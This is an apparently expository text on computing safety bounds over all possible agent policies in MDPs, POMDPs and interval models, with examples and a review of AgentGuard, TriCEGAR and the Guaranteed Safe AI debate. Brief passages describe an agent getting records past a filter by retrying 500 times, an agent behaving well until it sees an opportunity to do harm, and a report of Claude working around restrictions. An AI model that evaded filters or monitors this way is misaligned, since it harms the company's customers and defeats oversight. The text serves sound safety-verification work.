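A wrong model affects both kinds of evaluation, except where the evaluator measures the policy from real runs. If five suppliers each update their software every month, an evaluator has to examine 60 policies a year, while one calculation of the bounds covers them all. Further questions about one policy can also take a long time to answer. In the bridge study, calculating the failure probability took 51 seconds, but each of the four tests in which Gross fixed the policy's belief about the budget year took 30 to 42 minutes.

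### What each approach offers its users

The bounds are especially useful to an authority that approves treatment software, because it can apply them without the suppliers' cooperation. Suppose the authority has a sound model of sepsis care with the limits that Gross found. If it requires a survival probability of 0.60, it can approve every product that uses only the treatments in the model, including future updates. If a supplier reports a survival probability of 0.93 in that model, the authority knows that the calculation is wrong, because no policy exceeds 0.8751. Before a research funder pays for another learning algorithm, the authority can also tell it how much room for improvement remains.

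The manager of the blood bank, by contrast, intends to use one ordering system, and the possibility that some other system might never order platelets is no reason to reject it. She needs to know that this system has a 2.9% chance of running out within 100 days, and that about half of the shortages would come without warning. She can then arrange an emergency supply from another hospital and ask staff to raise the alarm when fewer than five units remain. She can see from the best case that it is worth asking for a better system, and the engineers can see from the detailed evaluation where to start. For the bridges, they would change the reward so that neglect in the final years no longer increases it, train the policy again, and repeat the evaluation.

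## When are the bounds tight, and when do they say almost nothing?

People call bounds tight either when they are attained or when the gap between them is small. A bound is attained if some policy has exactly that safety probability, so no stronger bound would be true. If the gap is small, the site manager knows roughly how safe any robot will be. The delivery robot's bounds, 0.70 and 0.98, are both attained, but they are 0.28 apart, so much remains uncertain about how safe the robot will be.

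### Bounds that some policy attains

In a finite MDP whose state the agent can observe, memoryless deterministic policies attain both bounds, so a better algorithm cannot narrow the range between them. The analyst can narrow it only by ruling out policies the agent cannot follow or by changing the model.

*Decisiveness for countable MDPs and insights for NPLCSs and POMDPs* (Bertrand, Bouyer and colleagues, 2020) notes that in models with infinitely many states, some policy still attains the lowest probability of harm if each state offers finitely many actions, but there may be no policy that attains the highest. Suppose an agent can prepare an attack for as many days as it likes, and an attack after $n$ days succeeds with probability $n/(n+1)$. The agent can get as close to certain success as it wants by waiting longer, but if it waits forever it never attacks. The worst-case bound on the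 probability of safety is therefore 0, although every policy has a positive probability of safety.

### When the gap is zero

Let $m(s)$ and $M(s)$ be the lowest and highest crash probabilities from state $s$, and let $g(s) = M(s) - m(s)$ be the gap. The gap at the start is zero exactly when it is zero in every state the agent can reach.

One direction is obvious, because the start is itself such a state. For the other, take any safe state $s$ and any action $a$ available there. An agent could take $a$ and then follow either the most dangerous policy or the safest one, so

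$$M(s) \ge \sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\,M(s') \qquad\text{and}\qquad m(s) \le \sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\,m(s')$$

Subtracting the second inequality from the first gives

$$g(s) \;\ge\; \sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\, g(s')$$

Because no gap is negative, $g(s)=0$ implies that every state that can follow $s$ also has a gap of zero. Repeating this step along each path shows that the gap is zero at every state reachable from $s$. Once the agent enters an unsafe state, both crash probabilities are 1, so the gap is zero. With a fixed horizon, the state must include the number of steps left.

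A zero gap therefore means that no decision affects safety, but the agent may still be unsafe. For example, if a machine fails three times in ten and the agent only chooses the colour of its warning light, both safety bounds are 0.70.

A small gap is a weaker condition, because the gap can be small even when there is an important decision, if the agent rarely faces it. Each of the robot's patches has a gap of 0.5, and on the short route the robot reaches one of them half the time, so by the inequality the gap at the start is at least 0.25. If the robot met bad ground once in a thousand runs, the same patches would account for a gap of only 0.0005 at the start, but a robot standing on one would be in just as much danger.

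An analyst can also divide the gap among individual decisions, just as they can divide the learned policy's avoidable risk. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) uses a general formula for this. For the robot's worst policy, taking the short route contributes 0.03 and each of the two wrong reactions contributes 0.125, which adds up to the gap of 0.28.

The gap must be small if the agent rarely has a real choice. Suppose all policies act alike until an emergency, which happens in 1% of runs. Any two policies then have the same results in the other 99%, so the gap is at most 0.01. Bounds on other quantities can be narrow for the same reason. In the board game Orchard, where the players choose a fruit only when the die shows a basket, Volk and colleagues found that the average game lasts between 20.88 and 22.34 rounds, whatever strategy the players use.

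### Agents that cannot follow the extreme policies

The robot's worst policy continues on patch A and brakes on patch B, so only a robot that can tell the patches apart can follow it. A robot that can't tell them apart is safe on the short route with probability 0.825 however it brakes, so the lowest safety probability rises from 0.70 to 0.825. The highest is still 0.98, because the robot needs no sensor to take the long route. The original bounds remain correct for this robot, since every policy it can follow is also a policy in the MDP, but the worst-case bound is 0.125 lower than it needs to be.

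A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) includes this kind of limit. It is an MDP with an observation for each state, and its policies can use only past observations and the agent's own past actions. This limit sometimes makes no difference. When Volk and colleagues hid the trees in Orchard so that players could see only which kinds of fruit were left, the highest chance of winning was still about 0.631, because players can remember what they have picked. When someone secretly stole fruit before the game began, memory was no longer enough, and the highest chance was 0.660, compared with 0.666 for players who could see everything.

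The tighter bound of 0.825 covers every program that could run on the robot only if the manager is right about what the robot's sensors can detect. She did not need to know this for the 0.70 bound. If the two patches make the wheels vibrate differently, new software could learn to tell them apart by the vibration, and the worst case would fall back to 0.70.

Limited memory can make the best-case bound too optimistic. Suppose a robot passes two identical-looking crossings and must turn left at the first and right at the second, or it crashes. The MDP's bounds on its chance of survival are 0 and 1. A robot that remembers the first crossing can always get through, but one without memory that always makes the same turn is certain to crash. If it turns left at random with probability $r$, it survives with probability $r(1-r)$, which is at most 0.25. Memory and randomness cannot improve the bounds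 when the agent observes the full state, but here both affect its chance of survival. *Synthesizing POMDP Policies* (2026) proves that whenever an agent can stay safe with certainty, it can do so with finite memory, though the amount needed can be exponential in the worst case.

Bounds can also be loose when a system's components do not share all their information. In *Quantitative Model Checking Revisited*, Giro and D'Argenio describe one man who tosses a coin and hides it, and another who guesses the result. The guess is right with probability at most 1/2, but a model checker that treats the two men as a single MDP gives a maximum of 1, because a policy in that MDP may choose the guess after seeing the coin. The same mistake can make a secure system look insecure. If a cash machine allows three guesses at a random four-digit PIN, a thief succeeds with probability 0.0003. In an MDP whose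 state includes the PIN, the worst policy types it in, so the worst-case bound on safety is 0.

To get the correct maximum, the analyst must consider only combinations of local policies, one for each component, each based on what that component can observe. Giro and D'Argenio prove that no algorithm can compute this maximum for every system, or even approximate it. Their later paper, *Distributed probabilistic input/output automata*, describes a method that looks for dangerous runs the separate components could not produce, and uses them to tighten the ordinary bounds step by step.

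### Why exact bounds can be impossible to compute

An agent that does not observe its state can keep a belief, which is a probability $b(s)$ for each state it might be in. After it takes action $a$ and observes $o$, its new belief is

$$b'(s') = \frac{\sum_{s} b(s)\,P(s,a,s',o)}{\sum_{s''}\sum_{s} b(s)\,P(s,a,s'',o)}$$

where $P(s,a,s',o)$ is the probability of moving to $s'$ and observing $o$. If we treat beliefs as states, the POMDP becomes an MDP that the agent can observe. The difficulty is that this new MDP usually has infinitely many states. In one example from Bertrand and colleagues, the probability that the agent is still in danger after $n$ identical signals is $2/(3^n+1)$, which is 1/2 after one signal, 1/5 after two and 1/14 after three. Every further signal produces a new belief.

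Madani, Hanks and Condon (1999), in *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning*, proved that over an unlimited horizon, no algorithm can determine in every case whether some plan succeeds with a probability above a given threshold. The result also covers problems about avoiding certain states, and the corresponding approximation problems. According to Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs*, no algorithm can even tell in general whether the highest probability of reaching a target is above 2/3 or below 1/3. If the target is a crash, no algorithm can always tell whether the worst-case bound on safety is below 1/3 or above 2/3.

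*Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) points out that the problem is undecidable even when the agent observes nothing. Such an agent has to choose its whole sequence of actions in advance, and that sequence can describe the run of a computer program step by step. A small POMDP cannot store the whole description, but it can check at random whether each step follows from the one before, so that the agent is likely to reach the target only if the description is correct and the program stops. An algorithm that computes the highest probability of reaching the target would therefore determine whether any given program stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

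The best-case bound on safety is easier to approximate. *An algorithmic approximation of the infimum reachability probability for Probabilistic Finite Automata* (Giro, 2010) gives an algorithm that gets as close as desired to the lowest probability of reaching a target when the agent observes nothing. Bertrand and colleagues did the same for all finite POMDPs. Their algorithm follows the agent's beliefs and stops once the agent has probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ of being in a set of states where some policy can avoid harm forever. Stopping there causes an error of at most $\varepsilon$. From every other belief, the chance of harm is above some fixed minimum whatever the agent does, so every run eventually ends in harm or a stop. In the example above, with $\varepsilon = 1/8$, the algorithm stops after the third signal.

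This method does not work for the highest probability of harm. By looking further ahead, software can find policies with higher and higher probabilities of harm, which approach the true maximum. But an agent may collect information for any length of time before it acts, so the software generally cannot determine how much higher the probability could go. A manager with an unknown robot needs this worst-case bound, which no algorithm can approximate in every case.

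She still has several options. The bound of 0.70 from the fully observed MDP is always correct, even if it is pessimistic. With a fixed horizon, an algorithm can in principle compute the exact answer. However, Fijalkow and colleagues note that even deciding whether a policy can reach a given total reward is PSPACE-complete, and computer scientists expect the time needed for such problems to grow exponentially. Limiting the agent's memory also helps. No algorithm can decide in general whether policies with unlimited memory can get arbitrarily close to certain success, but *Limit-sure reachability for small memory policies in POMDPs is NP-complete* (2024) reports that the question is decidable, though still hard, when memory is small.

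Current tools calculate an upper and a lower limit on each bound. *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (2024) describes how PRISM selects a grid of beliefs and replaces each belief outside the grid with a mixture of nearby grid beliefs. This effectively gives the agent extra information, which cannot lower the highest probability of harm, so the result is an upper limit that holds for every policy. PRISM then evaluates the resulting policy on the real POMDP to get a lower limit. Storm uses an improved grid for the upper limit, and gets the lower limit by exploring beliefs from the initial one and cutting off the search. If the two limits are too far apart, the user can make the grid finer. *Under-Approximating Expected Total Rewards in POMDPs* (2022) notes that Storm can calculate the lower limit alone, whereas PRISM always has to calculate both.

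For the Orchard game with stolen fruit, Storm's two bounds agreed to five decimal places, but in general they are not guaranteed to meet. *Verification of indefinite-horizon POMDPs* (2020) reports that a model's size is a poor guide to its difficulty, and that models with finitely many beliefs are quite common and straightforward to analyse.

In 2026 Fijalkow and colleagues found a larger class of POMDPs for which the limits always meet. In these POMDPs, an agent that knows its current state can work out its next state from its action and the observation that follows. The class covers many cases where the hidden fact never changes, such as a robot that does not know which of two maps of a site is correct.

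### Coarse groups of states

Analysts often merge similar states to keep a model small. Merging them by bisimulation doesn't change the bounds, but rougher grouping can make the bounds too wide or too narrow, depending on how the analyst combines the probabilities.

Merging the robot's two patches into one "bad ground" state can make the bound too pessimistic, because a cautious analyst assumes that each action there may be as dangerous as it is on the worse patch. If patch B were harmless, the true worst case would be 1 − 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.85, but the merged model would give 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.70.

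If the analyst averages over the patches instead, braking and continuing are each safe with probability 0.65. The bounds become 0.825 and 0.98, which are correct only if the robot cannot tell the patches apart. If it can, the bounds are wrong, and the gap is narrower only because the model leaves out the difference between the patches.

The sepsis model averages in this way over the patients in each of its groups. Gross acknowledges that this inevitably loses clinical detail. The survival bounds of 0.633 and 0.8751 therefore apply only to treatment rules that ignore differences within a group. A doctor who gives two patients in the same group the different treatments they need might do better than 0.8751, and one who swaps those treatments might do worse than 0.633.

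### The effect of time

Even exact bounds can become uninformative as an agent keeps working. If the delivery robot carries out $n$ independent missions, its bounds for avoiding a crash on all of them are $0.70^n$ and $0.98^n$:

| Missions | Worst-case bound | Best-case bound | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.98 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.34 | 0.94 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| 30 | 0.00002 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
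| 100 | Less than 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 300 | Practically 0 | 0.002 | 0.002 |

After ten missions, the manager knows almost nothing about whether an untested robot will have crashed, but after 300 she knows a lot, because nearly every robot will have crashed at least once. The gap between the bounds grows and then shrinks, so she should always look at the bounds themselves too.

Over an unlimited horizon, the worst-case bound is either 0 or depends on the agent eventually losing its power to do harm. Take a finite MDP with $N$ states in which the agent can always find some path to an unsafe state, however unlikely. If $\eta$ is the smallest positive transition probability, an agent that follows the shortest path succeeds within $N$ steps with probability at least $\eta^N$. It can try again whenever it fails, so its chance of remaining safe after $k$ attempts is at most

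$$(1-\eta^N)^k$$

which shrinks to zero as $k$ grows. The worst-case bound is therefore above 0 only if a run may end up in states from which no policy can reach an unsafe one. The robot's goal is such a state, because the run ends there.

The best-case bound stays above 0 under a milder condition, which is that the agent can reach states where some policy avoids harm forever. Doing nothing is often enough, so an agent that runs indefinitely can easily have a worst-case bound of 0 and a best-case bound of 1.

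### Agents with wide powers

Giving an agent a new action either widens the gap between the bounds or leaves it the same. The agent can ignore the action and follow any of its old policies, so the best case cannot get worse and the worst case cannot get better. Agents with many actions therefore tend to have bounds near 0 and 1.

Consider a software agent with access to a company's email, files and payments. The agent could choose to do nothing, so the best-case bound on the probability of safety is 1. It could also try to send the customer records to a stranger. If a filter blocks each attempt independently with probability 0.99, an agent that tries 500 times gets the records out with probability $1 - 0.99^{500}$, or about 0.993, so the worst-case bound is about 0.007.

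*Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) uses the same kind of worst case for agents that work with software tools. The quantity to certify is the highest probability of harm within a fixed number of steps, over every controller that takes only admissible actions in each state. The result depends heavily on which actions are admissible. If one of them causes harm directly, the probability will be close to 1.

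Bounds near 0 and 1 can seem useless, because every probability lies between 0 and 1 and the company could have written down this range without building a model. The company also could not use the worst-case bound to decide which agents to admit, because no capable agent would pass. Human employees would fail too, since a warehouse worker with keys and matches could burn the building down. The best-case bound does not help either. Huh and Yang note that the maximal safe set contains the safe set of every individual policy. If the agent can always switch itself off, the maximal safe set contains every state that is not already unsafe, including many in which the actual agent would do damage.

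By calculating a range of 0 to 1 rather than assuming it, the company learns that its filter, file permissions and payment limits do not make every possible agent safe, and that harm is not inevitable either. Safety therefore depends on how the agent behaves. Anyone who argues that the agent is safe needs evidence about its policy, from tests or from answers to a few well-chosen queries, or else has to take away some of its powers. The company can see from the worst policy which powers are the most dangerous.

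This reply works only if the agent could follow the extreme policies. In the cash machine example, the worst-case bound is also 0, because the MDP wrongly lets the policy use a PIN that the thief does not know. The customer's safety does not depend on the thief's good behaviour. Before the company concludes that everything depends on the agent, it should check that each step of the worst policy uses only information the agent would have. The leak of customer records passes this check, because an agent needs no secret knowledge to attach a file to an email 500 times.

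## What happens to the bounds when the model of the environment is wrong?

The delivery robot's worst-case bound of 0.70 holds for any software, but only on a site that matches the analyst's description. If braking on patch B is safe with probability 0.2, rather than the 0.4 the analyst assumed, a robot that reacts wrongly on both patches is safe with probability 0.65, which is below the bound. Such a mistake in the model can mislead the site manager about every robot she admits because of the bound, not just about one robot, as a mistake in testing that robot would.

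### Wrong numbers, missing outcomes and missing actions

A wrong probability can make a bound too high or too low. In the robot's model, an error about a patch shifts the bound by at most a quarter of the error's size, because the robot reaches each patch at most a quarter of the time. The survey *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) warns that small errors can accumulate over long runs. For example, if the analyst puts the risk of harm at 0.001 per step but the true risk is 0.002, the predicted chance of getting through 1,000 steps safely is 0.37, while the true chance is 0.14.

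If the analyst leaves an unsafe outcome out of the model, harmful runs count as safe. Suppose the long route crosses a footpath, and in 5% of runs the robot hits a pedestrian but still reaches its goal. If the analyst listed only crashes as unsafe, the long route's safety probability is 0.98 in the model, but its true value is 0.93. The best-case bound should be 0.95, which the robot attains by taking the short route and reacting correctly. A designer who trusted the model would choose the long route, even though the short route can be safer.

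As with the merged patches, the bounds can be wrong if the model leaves out a state that the robot can detect and exploit, such as frost on the ground.

Leaving an action out of the model can make unknown agents look safer than they are, because adding an action can lower the worst-case bound but never raise it. If the robot can also leave through a gate that the model omits, onto a motorway where it is certain to crash, the true worst-case bound is 0. The learned policy's value is still 0.825 because that policy never uses the gate. Software agents can easily find actions that nobody listed. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use, in most cases by working around a restriction instead of stopping.

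An analyst who is unsure whether the agent can take some action should include it in the model. The worst-case bound may then be too pessimistic, but it is still a valid lower limit. The same is true if the analyst treats a doubtful state as unsafe. Neither precaution helps with actions and outcomes that the analyst never thought of.

### Using ranges instead of exact probabilities

An analyst who has the right states and actions but doubts the probabilities can use an interval MDP, which gives each transition a lowest probability $\ell$ and a highest probability $u$. After action $a$ in state $s$, the next state may follow any probability distribution $\mu$ within these ranges:

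$$\mathcal{P}(s,a) = \{\mu : \ell(s,a,s') \le \mu(s') \le u(s,a,s') \text{ for every } s'\}$$

A robust MDP is more general because it allows any set $\mathcal{P}$ of plausible transition functions, called the uncertainty set. Grand-Clément (2026), in lecture notes also titled *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, describes the problem as a game in which the designer chooses a policy and an opponent, often called nature, then chooses the least favourable transition function from the set.

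Let $p_P(\pi)$ be the safety probability of policy $\pi$ when the transition probabilities are $P$. Three values are then of interest:

$$\inf_{P \in \mathcal{P}}\,\inf_{\pi}\, p_P(\pi), \qquad \sup_{\pi}\,\inf_{P \in \mathcal{P}}\, p_P(\pi), \qquad \sup_{P \in \mathcal{P}}\,\sup_{\pi}\, p_P(\pi)$$

When the correct model is unknown, there are three bounds on the safety probability to consider. The first is the lowest probability over all policies and models. The second is the highest probability that a single policy can guarantee whichever model is right. The third is the highest probability over all policies and models.

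Suppose the analyst knows only that the long route is safe with probability between 0.96 and 0.99, and that each probability of a safe reaction on a patch may be off by 0.05 in either direction. The probabilities of reaching the patches are still exact.

| Policy | Least favourable model | Most favourable model |
|---|---|---|
| Long route | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Short route, right reactions | 0.925 | 0.975 |
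| Short route, always brake | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Short route, wrong reactions | 0.675 | 0.725 |

The lowest value over policies and models is therefore 0.675, and the highest is 0.99. The best guarantee from one policy is 0.96, which the robot gets by always taking the long route. A designer who writes the robot's software can choose that policy and promise 0.96, but a manager who knows nothing about the software has to plan with 0.675.

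These ranges also make some verdicts less certain. At a required level of 0.69, every robot passes under the original model, but some may now fail because the true worst-case bound could be anywhere from 0.675 to 0.725. At a required level of 0.98, some policy just passes under the original model. But no policy passes if the long route is only 0.96 safe, because the short route is safe with probability at most 0.975. In both cases, the manager needs better data about the site.

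Finding the lowest value takes only a small change to the optimality equations. For the highest crash probability, the software now maximizes over both the actions and the permitted distributions:

$$x_s = \max_{a}\; \max_{\mu \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)} \sum_{s'} \mu(s')\, x_{s'}$$

The calculation finds the worst distribution by first giving every next state its lowest permitted probability. It then assigns the remaining probability to the most dangerous states first, up to their upper limits. For the designer's guarantee, the first maximum, which is over actions, becomes a minimum because the designer chooses the safest action. The calculation still uses the worst distribution for each action.

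### Estimating the ranges from data

The ranges can come from counting what happened. If someone tries an action $N$ times in a state and a particular next state follows $k$ times, the estimated probability is $k/N$. *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes* (2022) uses Hoeffding's inequality to put a margin on each side of such an estimate:

$$w = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\gamma)}{2N}}$$

Here $\gamma$ is the permitted chance that the range misses the true probability. Setting $\gamma = \delta/m$ ensures that all $m$ ranges in a model contain their true probabilities at once with confidence $1-\delta$, because the chances of a miss then add up to at most $\delta$.

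The robot's model has five unknown probabilities, one for the long route and one for each of the two reactions on each patch. We can be 95% confident that all five ranges contain the true probabilities if each range misses with probability at most 0.01. A margin of 0.05 then requires about 1,060 trials of each reaction on each patch.

The Clopper–Pearson method calculates a range directly from the binomial distribution. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) prefers it because its ranges are typically narrower. For example, if the robot crashes in 12 of 600 runs on the long route, Clopper–Pearson gives a range of about 0.96 to 0.99 for the probability of avoiding a crash, and Hoeffding's inequality gives 0.91 to 1. With ranges like these, the manager can be 95% confident that every policy is safe with probability at least 0.675.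 The data describe the site, so she can collect them with any robot that has the same brakes and wheels, and use them for all future software.

If nobody has ever tried an action in some state, there are no results to count, so *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2026) gives the probability of each possible result the range from 0 to 1. If no robot had ever continued on patch A, the lowest value would fall from 0.675 to 0.5875, because continuing there might always end in a crash. A bound calculated this way falls when data are missing, so the manager can see that there is a gap.

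The stated confidence also depends on how people collect the data. *Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (2023) points out that Hoeffding's inequality requires independent samples from one fixed distribution, so it does not apply if the environment changes. For example, a thousand trials in summer can give a narrow range that is wrong in winter. The ranges also cover only the states in the model, so even a million runs would not account for the pedestrian on the footpath, whom the model omits.

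### When separate ranges are too cautious

An interval MDP lets nature choose each probability separately, even if the real probabilities depend on the same unknown fact. Suppose the only uncertainty about the patches is how slippery the ground is that day. Slippery ground lowers the safety of braking by some amount $t$ and raises the safety of continuing by the same amount, on both patches, with $t$ between −0.05 and 0.05. The worst policy continues on A and brakes on B, so its safety probability is

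$$0.5 + 0.25\,(0.4 + t) + 0.25\,(0.4 - t) = 0.70$$

The unknown $t$ cancels out, and the lowest value over all policies is exactly 0.70. With separate ranges, the result is 0.675, because the calculation then allows patch B to be slippery while patch A is dry. The lower figure is still a valid lower bound, but those two conditions cannot occur on the same day.

Schnitzer and colleagues use such connections to get more out of the same data. In one of their examples, a rover on Mars receives commands over two satellite channels whose reliabilities, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, are unknown. At each position, the chance of successful communication is $v_1\theta_1 + v_2\theta_2$, where the weights $v_1$ and $v_2$ are known. A range from $\ell$ to $u$ for one position therefore restricts both reliabilities:

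$$\ell \le v_1\theta_1 + v_2\theta_2 \le u$$

The method keeps only the pairs $(\theta_1, \theta_2)$ that satisfy the restrictions from all positions. This can narrow the ranges even for places the rover has never visited.

If no pair satisfies all the restrictions, the assumed formula is probably wrong. If the formula is correct and the confidence level is 99.9%, this happens with probability at most 0.001. So data can sometimes reveal a mistake in a model's structure, as well as in its numbers.

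The exact worst case is hard to compute when probabilities are connected. Grand-Clément proves that for general uncertainty sets, the problem is NP-hard even for a single fixed policy, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. Schnitzer and colleagues therefore let the worst case use a different pair $(\theta_1, \theta_2)$ for each state and action, as long as each pair satisfies all the restrictions. The result is more cautious than the exact answer, so the guarantee still holds, and it is never more cautious than separate ranges. They added the method to PRISM and tested it on models with up to 1.7 million states, where it gave substantially tighter ranges than the standard method.

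Memory can also be useful when the unknown probabilities are linked. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, the agent repeatedly chooses between two actions. One always leads to a good state and the other to a bad one, but the agent does not know which is which. A policy without memory can guarantee a good result only half the time, while a policy that remembers the first result can get every later choice right. Memory affects only the guarantee that one policy can give. It does not change the lowest value over all policies and models, because for any fixed probabilities, some memoryless policy does as badly as any policy can.

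### Models learned from an agent's own runs

Nobody has a table of transition probabilities for a software agent with dozens of tools, so *AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) proposes learning one while the agent works. The software records each tool call with the states before and after it, updates an MDP from the counts, and analyzes the MDP with Storm. Unlike ProbGuard, which learns a Markov chain, AgentGuard leaves the choice of tool open, so it can compute minimum and maximum values over all policies.

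Koohestani's example is RepairAgent, a language-model agent that fixes bugs in programs. Its states are stages of the work, such as collecting information or trying a fix. AgentGuard can compute the highest probability of a successful fix, the lowest expected number of steps, or the highest probability that the agent never writes a fix.

Developers have to define AgentGuard's states by hand. *TriCEGAR* (Koohestani, Görpelioğlu and colleagues, 2026) automates this step with a decision tree. The tree sorts situations by simple questions, such as whether the agent has written any files yet, which are chosen to best predict which tool the agent will use next. Each leaf becomes a state. The tree may therefore merge a harmless situation with a dangerous one if the agent tends to use the same tool in both. A planned second step would split such groups when they cause errors, but the published prototype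 does not include it.

The worst-case and best-case bounds from these learned models depend on what the agent has done so far. The TriCEGAR prototype treats any transition it has not observed as absent. Suppose it recorded the delivery robot only under the learned policy, which always takes the short route and brakes. The recorded MDP would have only one action in each state, so with enough data both bounds would be 0.825, as if no decision mattered. Now suppose an update makes the robot sometimes continue on patch A. Once the prototype has recorded this often enough, the worst-case bound falls to 0.70, though the site has not changed.

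| How the model treats actions the robot has never tried | Worst-case bound | Best-case bound |
|---|---|---|
| As impossible | 0.825 | 0.825 |
| As possible, with unknown results | 0 | 1 |
| With their true probabilities | 0.70 | 0.98 |

In the first row, the bounds cover only policies made up of choices the robot has already made. These bounds may be enough to monitor an agent that does not change, but they don't cover new software, and they can mislead an evaluator if the agent behaves well until it sees an opportunity to do harm. To get from the second row to the third, someone has to list the available actions from another source, such as the agent's tools and permissions, and try them in a safe environment.

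Koohestani acknowledges that watching runs cannot prove anything about paths the agent never took. Koohestani and colleagues warn that the learned MDP may omit outcomes if the recorded runs cover too little of the agent's behaviour.

The TriCEGAR prototype also leaves out the worst case, since it computes only the highest probability of success and the lowest probability of failure. Koohestani and colleagues suggest using such limits as conservative signs of risk. But if failure means harm, the lowest probability of failure is one minus the best-case bound, so it assumes that the agent always picks the safest tool it has been seen to use. A high value is still a serious warning, because failure is then likely whichever of the recorded choices the agent makes. But the agent may choose less safe tools, so a low value is little reassurance.

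Such methods are still rare for language-model agents. Of the 38 studies covered in the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, only ProbGuard uses probabilistic model checking. That count may be too low, because a later check found ten relevant papers that the original search had missed, including AgentGuard, which the survey mentions separately. According to the survey, existing verified systems handle plans of 5 to 30 actions, while realistic programming tasks can take hundreds.

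The survey also shows that a model of the environment can easily be wrong when a language model writes it. On a benchmark for turning ordinary descriptions into formal planning problems, 96.1% of the problems written by GPT-4o, a 2024 language model, followed the rules of the formal language, but only 24.8% matched the description. For the best specially trained model, 34.2% matched. A checker could therefore process nearly all of GPT-4o's problems without reporting an error and, in most cases, prove something about the wrong task.

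### Can anyone build a model that is good enough?

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes basing the safety of advanced AI on models of this kind. The approach has three parts: a mathematical model of the world, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that checks the AI's outputs against both. Nora Ammann, a co-author, answers critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). Her case for the approach starts from the fact that evaluators cannot try every input and every future situation. She argues that tests alone therefore cannot provide the kind of assurance that society expects of aircraft and nuclear power plants.

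Ammann argues that a model does not have to be exact, as long as every statement in it is true. This is a reply to critics who object that nobody can model the real world well enough. A model that includes only an upper bound of 50 degrees on a temperature can be right without predicting the temperature. Formal-methods researchers call a model that includes everything the real system might do a sound overapproximation. The interval MDP of the delivery site is one if the true probabilities lie within its ranges and no state or action is missing.

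Some critics also thought the proposal promised a failure rate of zero. Agustín Martínez Suñé replied that it aims to limit the risk, since the safety specification may itself involve probabilities of harm. The robot's bound of 0.675 is one such limit.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where the paper was drafted and turned down co-authorship, doubts that a sound model of anything complicated could still be useful. The robot example shows the difficulty. If the analyst widens every range on the patches to run from 0 to 1, the model is much more likely to be sound, but the lowest value falls to 0.5. Also allowing for unknown actions can lower it to 0.

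Hatfield-Dodds also complains that advocates talk about closed, well-understood settings when arguing that the method is feasible, but about advanced AI in general when arguing that it is important. Another commenter asked how anyone could write a sound overapproximation of human psychology, since Ammann wants the approach to cover systems that might manipulate people. None of the replies gives such a model. A model that allowed a message to persuade its reader to do anything would be sound, but the worst-case bound would be close to 0 for any agent that can send messages.

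Steve Omohundro, another co-author, answers that engineers can design systems without having to model the whole world. Chip makers, for instance, follow design rules that make a chip's behaviour predictable. Omohundro suggests that DNA synthesis machines check each request against a list of sequences approved by a safety board. Nobody then has to predict what an unknown sequence would do to people, but the board still has to judge the approved sequences correctly. This approach works for narrow tasks that people can specify in advance, but it does not answer the question about psychology.

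In early 2025, Hatfield-Dodds called the programme "vaporware" because it had no convincing demonstration. Another commenter agreed about the lack of demonstrations but thought the label unfair when the paper was less than a year old and ARIA, a British research funding agency, was among those funding projects to test the idea. Omohundro expects AI to make formal proofs much easier to produce. That would help with the verifier, but even a perfect proof about the delivery site would not reveal that the model is missing the footpath.

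Ammann therefore wants to compare the model with what happens while the AI is running, and to switch to a trusted backup if the two disagree. Hatfield-Dodds likes the idea of monitoring but says it would be pointless if people really believed they had a guarantee. But the guarantee depends on the model, which monitoring can test. If robots crash in 10 of their first 100 runs on the long route, the manager has good reason to doubt her range of 0.96 to 0.99, because even at 0.96 the probability of that many crashes is below 1%. She would learn this only after ten crashes, so monitoring is a poor safeguard against harms that must not happen even once.

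## Can checking a few of an agent's decisions narrow the bounds?

An analyst can check a few of an agent's decisions instead of assuming nothing about it or evaluating its whole policy. The site manager may not have the delivery robot's software, but the supplier might tell her what the robot would do in a few situations. For each answer, she can delete the other actions in that state from her model. She then leaves all remaining choices open and computes both bounds again.

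The table shows what she would find out about the robot with the learned policy, which takes the short route and brakes on both patches.

| What the manager knows | Worst-case bound | Best-case bound |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.70 | 0.98 |
| It brakes on A | 0.825 | 0.98 |
| It brakes on A and B | 0.825 | 0.98 |
| It takes the short route | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| It takes the short route and brakes on B | 0.70 | 0.825 |
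| All three decisions | 0.825 | 0.825 |

Some answers don't narrow the bounds. Once she knows that the robot brakes on A, learning that it also brakes on B changes neither bound, because the worst remaining policy also brakes on B and the best one takes the long route. If she then learns that the robot takes the short route, none of its choices are still unknown, and both bounds equal the policy-specific value of 0.825.

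The number of answers she needs depends on the safety level she requires. If she requires 0.80, she can admit the robot as soon as she knows it brakes on A. If she requires 0.90, she can reject it after two answers, "short route" and "brake on B", because any policy with those two decisions is safe with probability at most 0.825.

### Why an answer can only narrow the interval

Let $K$ be the set of states in which the manager knows the agent's decision, and let $\Pi_K$ contain every policy that takes the agent's own action $\pi(s)$ in each state $s$ of $K$. The agent's policy is one of these, so

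$$\min_{\sigma \in \Pi_K} p(\sigma) \;\le\; p(\pi) \;\le\; \max_{\sigma \in \Pi_K} p(\sigma)$$

Each new answer can remove policies from $\Pi_K$ but never adds any. The minimum over the remaining policies cannot be lower than before, and the maximum cannot be higher, so the interval either shrinks or stays the same.

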